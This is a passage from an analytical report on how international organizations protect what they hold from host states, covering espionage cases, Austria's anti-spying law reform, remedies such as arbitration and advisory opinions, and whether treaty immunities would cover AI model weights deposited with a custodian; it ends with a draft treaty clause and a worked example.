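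Most other known cases involve an intruder whom nobody has publicly identified.

| Target | What the organization confirmed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, 2019 | A serious intrusion into core systems | A news site, *The New Humanitarian*, revealed it in January 2020; the UN named no culprit |
| ICRC, disclosed January 2022 | Intruders reached data on more than 515,000 people, held on servers at a company in Switzerland | The ICRC took the affected systems offline, published an account and named no culprit |
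| International Criminal Court, September 2023 | A targeted attack that the court believed was meant for espionage | Dutch authorities opened a criminal investigation; the court named no culprit |
| International Criminal Court, June 2025 | A new "sophisticated and targeted" attack | The court said it had contained the attack, but not whether any data was lost |

The sophistication of an attack suggests, but does not prove, that a state was responsible. The International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Russia's president six months before the 2023 attack and one for Israel's prime minister seven months before the 2025 attack. Several governments therefore had a motive, and the public evidence does not distinguish among them.

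The ICRC told the public about the intrusion into its systems within about a day of discovering it. The UN had known about an intrusion into its own systems for months before the press revealed it, and had not told most of the staff whose data might have been exposed. A company in Europe would probably have had to notify a data protection regulator, but the UN's immunity meant no regulator could make it do so. Depositors should therefore insist on a contractual right to prompt notice of any intrusion.

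### The IAEA's documents in Iran

In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA documents between 2004 and 2006 and used them to prepare for inspectors' questions. The newspaper relied on files that Israel had taken from Iran. In a May 2025 report, the IAEA itself described "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential documents belonging to the agency. Iran rejected the accusation.

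The IAEA has confirmed that Iran had the documents, but no public evidence establishes who took them or how. Losing such documents harms inspections because an inspector learns less from a question if the other side already knows what prompted it. By the time of the finding, Iran had held some of the documents for about 20 years, and its officials would still have known what they had read even if a court had ordered them returned.

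### Why Austria tolerated spying on its guests

Vienna hosts the IAEA, OPEC, the OSCE and several UN offices, but for decades Austrian law did little to punish people who spied on them. Section 256 of the criminal code makes it an offence to run or support a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria". A spy who copied the IAEA's files harmed the IAEA and perhaps some of its members, but a prosecutor had to show detriment to Austria.

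*Notwendige gesetzliche Anpassungen zur Stärkung der österreichischen Spionageabwehr* (Krisper, Einwallner and Stefan, 2021), a parliamentary motion from three opposition parties, described how this test worked. Austria's Supreme Court held in 1979 that an act need only be capable of harming the state's vital interests, so prosecutors did not have to prove actual harm. But authorities interpreted "detriment" inconsistently, and the test often did not cover foreign intelligence work that was not aimed specifically at Austria. The limitation period was also so short that investigators sometimes discovered cases too late for prosecution.

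Another provision, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*, punishes anyone who runs or supports a military intelligence service in Austria for a foreign power. It does not require detriment to Austria, so it might cover some spying on organizations, but the maximum sentence is only two years.

Austria probably had political reasons to leave the gap open. It is neutral, and it gains influence by giving rival governments a place to meet. Prosecuting their agents would have caused quarrels with countries it wanted to host, including friendly ones if the report about the BND is right. The gap also did Austria little harm as long as the organizations stayed.

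Parliament raised the penalty under section 256 in 2021 but kept the detriment test. In May 2024, Justice Minister Zadić (2024) told parliament that prosecutors had opened no new investigations under the section in the previous year and that courts had convicted nobody. By then, the arrest of Egisto Ott, a former Austrian intelligence officer accused of spying for Russia, had made reform urgent. The coalition could not agree on a bill and, according to Kurier's *Justizministerium plant strengere Regeln gegen Spionage*, only instructed prosecutors to pursue spying that did not directly harm Austria, though such an instruction cannot create a criminal offence.

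### Austria's 2026 draft

The next government presented a new draft on 11 November 2026. A new section 319a would make it an offence to spy on EU bodies or on international organizations with their seat in Austria, with a maximum sentence of five years. La Nación's *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* reports that the maximum for spying on Austria itself would rise from five years to ten. Recruiting agents and agreeing to be recruited would also become offences. The draft was still in consultation in mid-November, and parliament had not voted on it.

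According to Heute's *Kommt ganz sicher nicht*, Justice Minister Anna Sporrer argued that Austria has a duty to protect organizations from espionage and that hosting them benefits the country's reputation. Austria's promise to the IAEA about interception gives some support to her first point, since a host does little to honour that promise if it leaves interception by others unpunished.

The far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) says the draft could turn critics and reporters into criminals. In *Nicht echte Spione, sondern Oppositionelle, Aufdecker, Regierungs-und EU-Kritiker* (2026), its justice spokesman, Harald Stefan, objects that the draft counts danger to Austria's "reputation" or "prosperity" as harm to the country. He also points out that section 319a does not require the spying to be for a foreign power, so prosecutors might use it against a journalist investigating corruption in the EU.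 Stefan does not oppose all reform, since he co-signed the 2021 motion to widen section 256. A journalist is not a secret intelligence service in any ordinary sense, but a criminal law should not leave that to a prosecutor's judgment. His second objection would be easy to meet, because section 319 already contains a suitable phrase.

Other critics doubt that Austria can enforce the law. Martin Kreutner, an expert quoted in Heute's *Unredlich*, warned that punishing spying on every organization in Vienna would expose Austria to diplomatic risks, and noted that almost all embassies now have many antennas on their roofs. A prosecutors' representative told the newspaper *Die Presse* that current staff could not handle the extra work. The public-service union GÖD (2026) had already asked for more judges and prosecutors. Sporrer thought a staff increase of less than 10% would be enough.

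Foreign diplomats would remain immune from prosecution. Vindobona's *A Blow to “Antennenwald”* reports that earlier in 2026 Austria asked Russia to lift the immunity of embassy staff suspected of spying, and expelled them when Russia refused. By November the government had expelled eight Russian diplomats and refused 63 visas since taking office in March 2025. The new offence would therefore mostly affect people without diplomatic status, such as an employee who sells files or someone paid to photograph a building. That could still help a custodian, because a foreign embassy may need local recruits to reach the custodian's staff.

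A custodian might not qualify for the protection. The offence covers only organizations with their seat in Austria, so one with headquarters in Geneva and a storage site near Vienna could fall outside it. The March version, as Kurier quoted it, was also limited to EU bodies and other "supranational or intergovernmental" institutions, which might exclude a private-law foundation even if Austria had granted it immunities. A custodian negotiating with Austria should ask the government to cover both cases in the law itself, since a judge may not convict someone under a headquarters agreement alone.

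### Why a copy is worse than a seizure

When Israel took over UNRWA's training centre at Qalandia, the agency knew at once what it had lost and who had taken it. Other governments could object, and Israel could still return the building. The Pushkin Museum recovered its paintings, and even Czechoslovakia got back part of its gold.

If a spy copies a file, the organization still has the original and may not notice. If it finds out, it can demand that the state return or destroy the copy, but it cannot reliably check whether other copies exist. The state can therefore appear to comply while keeping the information. In 2013, the UN obtained no more than a promise about future conduct.

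Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Seizing a building puts a host's reputation at risk immediately, while secretly copying files does so only if someone exposes it. In the cases above, exposure usually brought a few days of embarrassment. Russia faced greater consequences for the OPCW operation, but it was a foreign state, so the host had good reason to publicize the operation. A host is unlikely to expose its own spying.

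The damage from a copied file depends on its contents. A delegation's voting plans lose most of their value after the vote, and a custodian can change a stolen password. The harm lasts longer when the custodian cannot change the information, such as a protected witness's name or a detainee's medical history. A thief who copied model weights could run the model for as long as it was useful. Copying matters much less for gold, because a thief who copies the inventory still has to get into the vault. A custodian should therefore sort its holdings by the value of a secret copy and give the strongest technical protection to what it cannot change.

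### What the law adds to technical security

Encryption and careful engineering can prevent theft that a treaty makes illegal but cannot stop. But they work poorly against a government that can openly order a custodian to hand over its keys. Immunity makes such orders unlawful, so a host that wants the contents while appearing to respect the treaty has to spy in secret. It must find a technical weakness or a disloyal employee without being noticed, which is difficult if the store is well defended. Immunity is therefore most useful to a custodian that already has good security.

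Once a spy is caught, the law also gives governments grounds for expulsions, sanctions and trials, which may discourage further attempts but cannot recover the stolen information.

The custodian can also keep the host's agencies off its premises and out of its networks. The host cannot insist on inspecting a server after an intrusion, installing monitoring equipment or reading logs. Such access could easily expose the material the custodian holds, because an investigator looking for an intruder may need to see almost everything.

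Inviolability can also deprive a custodian of help from the agency that knows most about foreign spies in the country. The OPCW's own guards would have had little chance of identifying four Russian officers in a parked car. The Dutch could watch them because they were outside the building, where inviolability did not apply. When spies break into an organization's network, however, much of the evidence is on the organization's own machines. Investigators cannot examine it without the organization's consent, and it may disappear while lawyers negotiate access.

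The host state may not always help the custodian. American analysts reportedly made use of Chinese spying on the UN, and any intelligence service may keep quiet about an intrusion to protect its sources. The headquarters agreement could require the host to warn the custodian of any threat it discovers. That duty would be hard to enforce, but it would give a friendly official a reason to pass on a warning.

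Warnings and police work outside the building require no access to the contents, so a custodian can accept both freely. For help inside the building, it should agree on emergency terms with the host before the first deposit arrives. The terms could let named investigators examine listed systems with the custodian's staff present, and forbid them to remove copies without consent. They should also state that this cooperation waives no immunity, so that the custodian need not rely on a court ruling like the one the World Bank obtained in Canada. If the custodian suspects the host, it needs a contract with investigators from another country, and the host should promise in advance to admit them without delay.

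## What happens when a host breaks the agreement

If a host breaks its promises, the organization has to persuade it to comply, get a ruling against it, or leave, because no international police force can put the organization back into its building. The organization usually protests first.

### Protest and negotiation

An organization can protest immediately. On the day Israel took over UNRWA's Qalandia training centre in August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres demanded that Israel leave, return the site and protect it from further damage, according to Xinhua's *UN chief condemns Israeli takeover of UN training center in East Jerusalem* (2026). A protest rarely changes a host's mind, but it stops the host from arguing later that the organization consented. In a letter quoted in Rosenberg's *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem* (2026), Guterres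 told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the UN had made "no waiver of its immunity". Guterres also reserved the UN's right to claim compensation, according to the Palestinian newspaper Felesteen.

Most host agreements require negotiation before arbitration, so a host can prolong the talks while it holds the building. The Dutch agreement for the UN's data centre limits the talks to three months, but the UN's agreement with the United States sets no limit. A custodian should ask for a short deadline and a standstill clause, which would require the host to withdraw its officials and leave the contents sealed until the dispute ends.

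### Arbitration

The BIS can take Switzerland to an arbitral tribunal that governments set up in 1930 for disputes over German reparations. Switzerland appoints a member for the case, and the president has a casting vote. No dispute between the two appears to have reached the tribunal, but between 2001 and 2003 it heard claims from former private shareholders who objected to the bank's compulsory purchase of their shares. It upheld the purchase but raised the price from 16,000 francs a share to almost 24,000.

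More recent agreements provide for a new panel for each dispute. Under the Government of Canada's (2024) agreement with the BIS for a technology centre in Toronto, each side has two months to name an arbitrator. If any seat is still empty after three months, either side can ask the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to fill it. The panel's decision is final.

Quick arbitration does not help if the agreement permits what the host did. The Canadian agreement preserves the authorities' right to safeguard national security and subjects the bank's dealings with financial institutions to Canadian sanctions. Its security clause, unlike the Swiss one, does not require the government to decide with the bank how to protect the bank's interests. Canada can also end the agreement with a year's notice. These terms may suit an office that develops technology, but a custodian should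 not copy them for a store.

### The Palestinian mission in New York

The best-known test of an arbitration clause came in 1988. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had kept an observer mission in New York since 1974, when the General Assembly invited it to take part in the UN's work. In December 1987 Congress passed an Anti-Terrorism Act that banned PLO offices in the United States from 21 March 1988.

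The UN argued that closing the mission would break the headquarters agreement, and in January it called for arbitration under section 21. It named its arbitrator, but the United States did not. Section 21 allows the President of the International Court of Justice to choose the third arbitrator but not to fill a seat that one side has left empty, so the United States could block the tribunal by not naming an arbitrator.

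On 2 March the General Assembly asked the court whether the United States had to arbitrate. Nine days later the American government announced that it would close the mission regardless of its obligations under the agreement, and that arbitration would serve no useful purpose. It also argued that there was no dispute to arbitrate while its own courts were considering the matter.

The court ruled unanimously on 26 April that the United States had to arbitrate. It found that a dispute existed even though the mission was still open, because the two sides already disagreed about whether the Act was compatible with the agreement. It added that a state cannot use its own law to escape a treaty. The court did not decide whether closing the mission would break the agreement, since that was a question for the arbitrators.

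The United States still did not appoint an arbitrator. It had already sued in a federal court in New York to close the mission, and on 29 June Judge Edmund Palmieri ruled against the government. Under American law a later statute can override a treaty, but only if Congress makes that intention clear. The Act mentioned neither the mission nor the headquarters agreement, so Palmieri held that the Act did not apply to the mission. He also held that he could not order the government to arbitrate. The government decided in August not to appeal.

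The mission stayed open because a judge read an American statute narrowly. If Congress had named the mission in the statute, he would probably have had to order it closed, and the UN would have been left with an opinion that the United States was already ignoring. An arbitration clause like Canada's would have given the UN a tribunal, but no way to enforce its award.

### Section 30 of the General Convention

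An organization cannot sue its host in the International Court of Justice, because the court's Statute allows only states to be parties. The UN can instead request an advisory opinion under section 30 of the General Convention, which makes the opinion decisive for both sides, although advisory opinions are not normally binding. The UN used this procedure successfully against Malaysia in the Cumaraswamy case.

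The Secretary-General cannot send the question to the court himself. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the request must come from the General Assembly, the Security Council, or another UN organ or agency that the Assembly has authorized. A new custodian would probably have to join the UN system to get that authorization. Even a decisive opinion has no enforcement procedure. The Charter lets a state ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment, but that provision does not cover advisory opinions.

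Section 30 also refers "all differences" over the convention to the court, which seems to let one member state sue another unless either has excluded this by a reservation. An ordinary suit has a large advantage, because the court can issue urgent orders before deciding the case. When South Africa sued Israel over Gaza under a different treaty, the court issued its first order four weeks later, in January 2024. No state appears to have sued Israel over UNRWA's buildings. A custodian's founders should include a similar clause in their treaty so that a depositor state can seek an order while its property is still in the store.

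### The 2025 opinion and UNRWA

On 19 December 2024 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had to the UN and other organizations working in the occupied Palestinian territory. The court answered on 22 October 2025 (International Court of Justice, *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025*). Ten of the eleven judges agreed that Israel must respect the immunities of the UN, including UNRWA, and of UN officials (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *International Court of Justice advisory opinion issued on the obligations of Israel*).

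The International Court of Justice's full opinion, *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), also states that Israel must address any concerns about UN immunities within the existing legal framework. A host that suspects abuse should therefore use the convention's procedures, such as asking for a waiver, instead of sending in the police.

AURDIP's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel's Obligations* (2025) notes that the court considered Israel's obligations but not the legal consequences of its conduct. Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026) finds most of the court's reasoning sound but some points ambiguous. The Assembly had not requested the opinion under section 30 of the convention, so the opinion was not decisive under the convention, although the convention still bound Israel.

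Israel's foreign ministry rejected the opinion as an attempt to impose political measures. The United States also criticized it, according to Israel National News' *UN chief threatens Israel with ICJ referral over anti‑UNRWA laws*. At the court's hearings, American lawyers had argued that an occupying power need not let a particular organization work in the territory if doing so would compromise the occupier's security. That argument concerns whether UNRWA may operate there and does not give Israel a right to enter or demolish buildings that the convention protects.

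Israel has not claimed a right to ignore its treaties. In a letter published in January (United Nations, 2025), Guterres quoted Israel's "steadfast commitment to international law". But in late December 2025 Israel's parliament tightened the law against UNRWA, and Guterres called for immediate repeal in UNSCO's *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*.

On 8 January 2026 Guterres wrote to Netanyahu that he could refer Israel to the court unless it repealed its laws against UNRWA and returned the agency's property, according to Reuters' *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to world court* (2026). Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the UN, accused Guterres of trying to intimidate Israel. On 12 January Israeli authorities entered an UNRWA health centre in East Jerusalem and ordered it to close temporarily, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable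 to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026). On 20 January they began demolishing the Sheikh Jarrah compound.

Guterres repeated the warning in mid-February and called for dialogue, according to Ynet's *UN chief threatens legal action against Israel over demolition of UNRWA compound*. By then most of the compound's structures were gone. He wrote again after the seizure at Qalandia, citing section 30. In the letter, which the press reported on 2 September, he warned that if Israel did not comply, "a situation may arise in which a dispute has crystallized". Danon replied that threats would not change reality, Felesteen reported.

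The wording is oddly cautious. Israel and the UN had disagreed openly about these buildings for months, and in 1988 the court found that a dispute existed even though no one had yet closed the Palestinian mission. The UN therefore probably has enough of a dispute already. Guterres may have held back because a second opinion would take months and Israel had rejected the first.

Other governments have mostly responded with statements and votes. Brazil, Jordan and Spain led a ministerial meeting in support of UNRWA on 24 September, according to Arab News' *UN member states back UNRWA at General Assembly amid ‘untenable’ status quo*. In November a General Assembly committee voted 143 to nine to back the agency's operations, as WAFA's *Palestine welcomes adoption of three draft resolutions on UNRWA* (2026) reports. In early December the Assembly voted 151 to eight to demand that Israel end its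 presence in the occupied territory, according to UA.News' *UN General Assembly demanded Israel end presence it called unlawful*. By then no UN body appeared to have asked for an opinion under section 30, and there was no sign that Israel had returned either site.

### Moving out

An organization that cannot change its host's behaviour may have to leave. The leading opinion on relocation concerns the World Health Organization's regional office in Alexandria. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, Arab governments wanted to move the office to Jordan. Egypt relied on its 1951 agreement with the organization, which either side could end on two years' notice if talks failed. Governments disagreed about whether that clause applied to a move, and in May 1980 the organization's assembly put the question to the International Court of Justice.

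The court answered on 20 December 1980 that Egypt and the organization owed each other cooperation in good faith, whether or not the clause applied. They had to consult about the conditions of any move and arrange it in an orderly way, with as little harm as possible. Whichever side wanted the move also had to give reasonable notice. The court did not set a period but pointed to the notice clauses in host agreements and to a general rule of treaty law that requires at least 12 months. The office stayed in Alexandria for about two more decades and then moved to Cairo.

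These duties protect an organization from sudden expulsion, but they could also delay the departure of a custodian that no longer trusts its host. A year's notice would give the host a year to copy or seize the deposits. The 1980 opinion concerned a host that had not raided the organization, so it does not settle how much notice an organization owes a host that has. A custodian's treaty should require notice only for closing the site and allow the custodian to remove deposits at any time.

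The UN has a strong position in New York because only the UN can decide to move its seat. If it left, parts of the agreement would stay in force while it wound up its work, and the United States could claim the land at a fair price. The BIS's headquarters agreement gives it no such control, because Switzerland can withdraw on two years' notice.

### How long the remedies take

| Remedy | Example | Time taken | Result |
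|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Guterres's letter of 8 January 2026 | None | Demolition began 12 days later |
| Pressure from another state | Russia and the paintings that Switzerland seized in 2005 | Hours | Switzerland released the paintings |
| Advisory opinion | Palestinian mission, 1988 | 8 weeks | The United States still did not arbitrate |
| Host's own courts | Palestinian mission, 1988 | 14 weeks | The mission stayed open |
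| Advisory opinion | WHO office in Egypt, 1980 | 7 months | The office stayed in Egypt |
| Advisory opinion | UN immunities and Israel, 2025 | 10 months | Israel rejected the opinion |
| Arbitration | BIS agreement with Canada | Up to 3 months before an outsider can fill empty seats | No known case |

Israel took over Qalandia in a day, and copying a two-terabyte drive takes about a thousandth of the time that even the 1988 opinion took. A slow remedy can still recover gold or a building, but a legal order is useful for data only if it arrives before the host has broken the encryption or obtained the keys.

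### What makes hosts comply

The income from hosting gives a large host little incentive to keep the agreement. New York City estimated in 2016 that the UN brought it about $3.7 billion a year, which is well under 1% of the city's economy. Prestige and influence probably matter more, especially to small states such as Austria and Switzerland. Any of these benefits may be enough to keep a host from quarrelling over taxes or parking, but not from taking something it considers vital to its security.

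Pressure from other governments works best when those governments can harm the host's interests. Switzerland had reason to fear a quarrel with Russia over the paintings. In the General Assembly, 151 states voted against Israel's position, but the United States, its most important ally, voted with it. A custodian should therefore consider who its depositors are and how much the host needs them, not just how many there are.

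It also helps if part of the host's own government wants to comply. In 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress that the United States was obliged to let the Palestinian mission's staff do their work at the UN. Congress still passed the Act, but his statement made it easier for Palmieri to conclude that the Act left the headquarters agreement intact.

A custodian could create something like the reciprocity that protects embassies by keeping stores in several countries and requiring each host to deposit something it needs in another host's store. If a host broke into the store on its own territory, the treaty could deny it access to its deposit abroad once an independent panel confirmed the breach. This would deter a host only if it valued its deposit more than what it could take and the host holding the deposit was willing to enforce the panel's decision.

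## Whether these protections would cover AI model weights

No international custodian appears to hold the weights of a leading AI model for other states, so there is no precedent like Argentina's reserves in Basel. But researchers have proposed ways to share control of weights and to run AI systems abroad. If a state did deposit a model, a court would have to apply the wording of existing agreements.

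### Proposals for holding weights and AI systems

In its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, sets out a detailed plan for nine governments to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

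If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. With nine founders, any six could unlock the weights and any four could block this. The United States would have 52% of the votes and half the data centres, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Splitting the weights and sharing access to the switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project.

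Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the same note, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard way to split a key. It acknowledges that the United States might not accept foreign kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

The note's plain-English draft treaty has no clause on immunities and also omits the key split and the switches. American police and courts could therefore reach half the project's data centres under ordinary American law, although the plan is designed to guard against the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains where many of the plan's ideas come from. Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The paper covers Intelsat's voting rules in detail but not its immunities, although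 the organization's 1971 agreement provided for them and for a headquarters agreement with the United States.

The key split also has a technical limit, because a data centre must decrypt the weights to run the model, at least inside its chips. Once six founders had agreed to ordinary use, a readable copy could exist in an American building. The other founders could turn off the machines, but they could not recall a copy that someone had already taken.

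*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. It recommends planning a response to the theft of weights, and cites a RAND report as evidence that companies may be unable to keep determined states out without government help. None of its seven safety features concerns immunity from a host state, since the project would be on its own government's territory.

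Proposals for digital embassies pay more attention to the host. They build on Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, which stores backups, and extend the idea to running software abroad, including AI systems, under the guest government's own law. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes sites protected by a treaty, like Estonia's, from sites protected by the host's statute. Bahrain has such a statute, and Saudi Arabia has drafted one covering arrangements that range from dedicated sites under a guest country's law to shared machines. A statute is quicker to adopt than a treaty, but the host can repeal it without asking its guests. The Forum's report calls for clear rules on immunities but does not draft any.

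The name "digital embassy" suggests more than the law provides. In Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept*, Jovan Kurbalija, a scholar of diplomacy, objects that a protected data vault does not represent a country or negotiate for it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains that these sites fall outside the Vienna Convention, so their protection depends on each agreement. It adds that a host's guarantees may not help against an embargo, a shortage of computing power or a technology company that withdraws access. Partners at the law firm Baker Botts, writing in Bloomberg Law, recommend a binding treaty, enforceable in the host's courts, with the highest level of immunity compatible with running a data centre.

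Digital embassies are mainly for a government's own data and systems. A custodian of model weights would hold, possibly for several governments at once, something that a company in another country had developed. Its founders would have to deal with the developer and the developer's government as well as the host state.

### Weights under existing clauses

The rule on archives offers the best existing protection, because section 4 of the General Convention covers documents that the UN holds but does not own. It is unclear, however, whether a file of numbers that nobody reads counts as a document. A host state could argue that archives are records of an organization's work, while a model is a tool. The custodian could reply that the rule exists to keep information confidential, and that Canada's Supreme Court read "archives" to mean the World Bank's entire collection of stored documents.

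The wording of newer agreements helps the custodian. "Data media" in the Bank for International Settlements' agreement with Switzerland would include a drive containing model weights in the bank's possession. The bank's agreement with the United Kingdom would cover the file itself, but only if the file related to the bank's activities. A court applying similar wording would probably accept weights as archives if the custodian's constitution made storing them one of its functions.

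The rules on property would protect the drives and chips if the custodian owned them. Under wording like that of the 1947 agencies' treaty, the rules would also protect equipment it administered for others. The weights are harder to protect because many legal systems do not treat information as property. In 1978 an English court held that a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it. A host that copied weights and left the drive in place could argue it had taken nothing. The Dutch agreement for the UN's data centre includes intellectual property, but it is unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, and any rights would usually belong to the developer.

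The BIS's 1936 protocol fits even less well, because its coverage depends on banking practice. Banks accept sealed packages, so a drive in a sealed box might qualify, but they do not customarily store customers' AI models on servers or run them. The protocol would therefore protect the weights at most while they were sealed away and unusable. It was also written to stop governments from taking or blocking valuables, and secretly copying the weights would do neither.

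These clauses can keep a host from reading the weights or removing the machines, but none of them guarantees that the model will keep running, which is a further problem for a depositor that needs to use it.

### How weights differ from gold and uranium

Nobody can recall stolen weights, as Kurosaki notes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), but easy copying also helps a depositor. A custodian can keep a complete copy of a model in each of five countries for little more than the cost of the drives, whereas the IAEA would have to divide its uranium stock to store some of it in a second country.

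Weights are useless without chips and electricity. The two-terabyte model described earlier would need 25 Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to hold its weights. Serving a whole government would take many more. Most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so a custodian needs suppliers that can legally deal with it under American export law.

Unlike gold, AI models quickly become outdated. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. On 16 July a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which ranked above Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights within days. The US government's AI evaluators estimated in May that one leading Chinese open model was about eight months behind the best models. In July they judged another comparable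 to an American model about six months older.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, questions whether the evidence for such estimates is solid. If they are roughly right, a state could download something as good as its deposited model within about eight months of that model's release. The state might still want its own copy because its software was built around it, or because it did not trust the alternatives. A stolen model can also stay dangerous after better ones appear, since it can still be used to find unrepaired software flaws.

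The developer may keep legal rights over the weights, and its government may claim control over where they go. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions.

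Treating access to a model as an export was new for the Commerce Department, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The United States had created a specific control on weights in January 2025, which covered even some weights trained abroad on American equipment (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*). It formally removed that control on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The repeal should not reassure a depositor much, because the June order relied on other powers and came in an unpublished letter.

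### A clause for a new agreement

The following draft is for a treaty among the host, the depositor states and any other state that joins. It assumes that the custodian's constitution lists storing and running AI models among its functions, and that other articles cover premises, staff, lawsuits and arbitration.

1. "Deposited material" means model weights that the custodian stores or runs for a depositor, in any form, whole or in part, encrypted or not. It includes all copies, backups and modified versions, the software needed to run them, all keys and shares of keys, and all records of their use.
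2. Deposited material is inviolable wherever it is and whoever owns or holds it. No party may search, seize, copy, inspect, alter, delete or block it, secretly or openly, in peace or in war, or order anyone else to do so.
3. The same protection applies to all computing equipment that stores or runs deposited material, including rented equipment and equipment under repair.
4. No party may compel anyone to reveal or use a key, or punish anyone for using a key as the custodian has instructed.
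5. The host must give the custodian's power and data connections the same priority as those of its own essential services. It must let deposited material and equipment leave its territory at any time, without an export licence.
6. A party that obtains deposited material without the custodian's consent must report this at once, return the material, and destroy all copies and any model that it has made from them.
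7. No security clause limits this article. In a fire or similar emergency, the host's services may enter to save life and property, but may not open or connect to computing equipment.
8. This article continues to apply until every depositor has removed its material, even if the rest of the agreement has ended.

The definition in paragraph 1 includes modified versions because a state could otherwise alter a stolen model slightly and call it a new one. The American rule of January 2025 also covered retrained or compressed weights. Paragraph 6 covers new models because a thief can train one on a stolen model's answers. That paragraph's duty would be very hard to enforce, but without it a state could lawfully keep the benefit of the theft.

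A host might reasonably refuse this clause, because an advanced model could help someone attack the host's networks and the host would have promised not to look inside. Kazakhstan can inspect the IAEA's uranium store for safety, and a state hosting dangerous software would want a similar right. The World Economic Forum suggests a joint commission and independent safety tests for digital embassies. Inspectors chosen by the host and the depositors could question a model and study its answers without seeing the weights. If the model failed their tests, the host could require the custodian to stop running it while the weights stayed encrypted in the store.

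### A worked example

Suppose Norway has a licence from an American developer to deposit a model's weights with a new custodian in Switzerland. Norway wants to keep using the model if the United States cuts off access. Norway, Switzerland, Brazil, Japan and Kenya have joined a treaty containing the clause above, but the United States has not. The custodian keeps the weights encrypted. Each member state has one key holder, a national who lives there, and any three of the five can unlock the weights. The custodian also has enough chips to run the model for Norway's government.

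#### A court order

If the developer claims that Norway has broken the licence and a Swiss judge orders the custodian to surrender the weights, the custodian's immunities from suit and execution apply, as does paragraph 2. Norway can also plead its own state immunity. These protections should be enough in Switzerland, whose courts upheld the BIS's immunity against creditors with valid judgments. They do not bind American courts, so the custodian should keep no property in the United States. The developer may have a sound claim and should be able to take it to arbitration.

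#### A police raid

The inviolability of the premises and equipment makes a raid unlawful, which is enough if the Swiss police respect the treaty. If they enter anyway, they cannot use the encrypted file without three key holders, and Switzerland can easily reach only one of them.

This protection fails if the model is running during the raid, because the police might extract readable weights from the machines. The custodian could use chips that encrypt their memory, and set the machines to erase it if someone tampers with them. The custodian could also run the model only when Norway has lost its normal access, so that a readable copy rarely exists. Seizing the machines would still end Norway's service, so the custodian needs a second site in another country.

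#### A power cut

Paragraph 5 gives the custodian priority for electricity. This helps in an ordinary shortage, but not when a damaged grid cannot deliver power. Without power, the weights survive but the model stops running. A modest generator could run 25 H100 chips, which draw less than 20 kilowatts in total. Ten thousand chips would need about seven megawatts before cooling, and running them through a long outage would take a great deal of fuel.

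If Switzerland cut the power deliberately, it would breach paragraphs 2 and 5, but arbitration would take months. A treaty would also do little to protect the site if another state attacked it in a war. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* describes an attack on a data centre after which airports stopped and businesses stalled. The protection is therefore enough for storing weights, but not for running a service that must stay online.

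#### An export ban by the United States

If the ban comes before delivery, no immunity applies, because the custodian has nothing to protect. If the weights have already arrived, Switzerland would break the treaty by helping the United States take them back. The United States may still claim legal control over them. The June order covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports from the United States, so a similar order might forbid the custodian from giving Norway access.

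The United States could not enforce that order inside the store, but it could sanction the key holders or cut off the supply of chips. Its November 2026 rule shows how such pressure might work. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre will not say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Inviolable archives let the custodian keep its records secret, but it might then be unable to buy chips, so it should publish a list of its depositors.

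The host would face pressure too. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the United States may consider import restrictions or new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The treaty protects the stored copy, but the custodian may lose the equipment and support it needs to run the model. Norway would need a binding promise from the United States before it relied on the deposit, much as the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

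#### A covert copy

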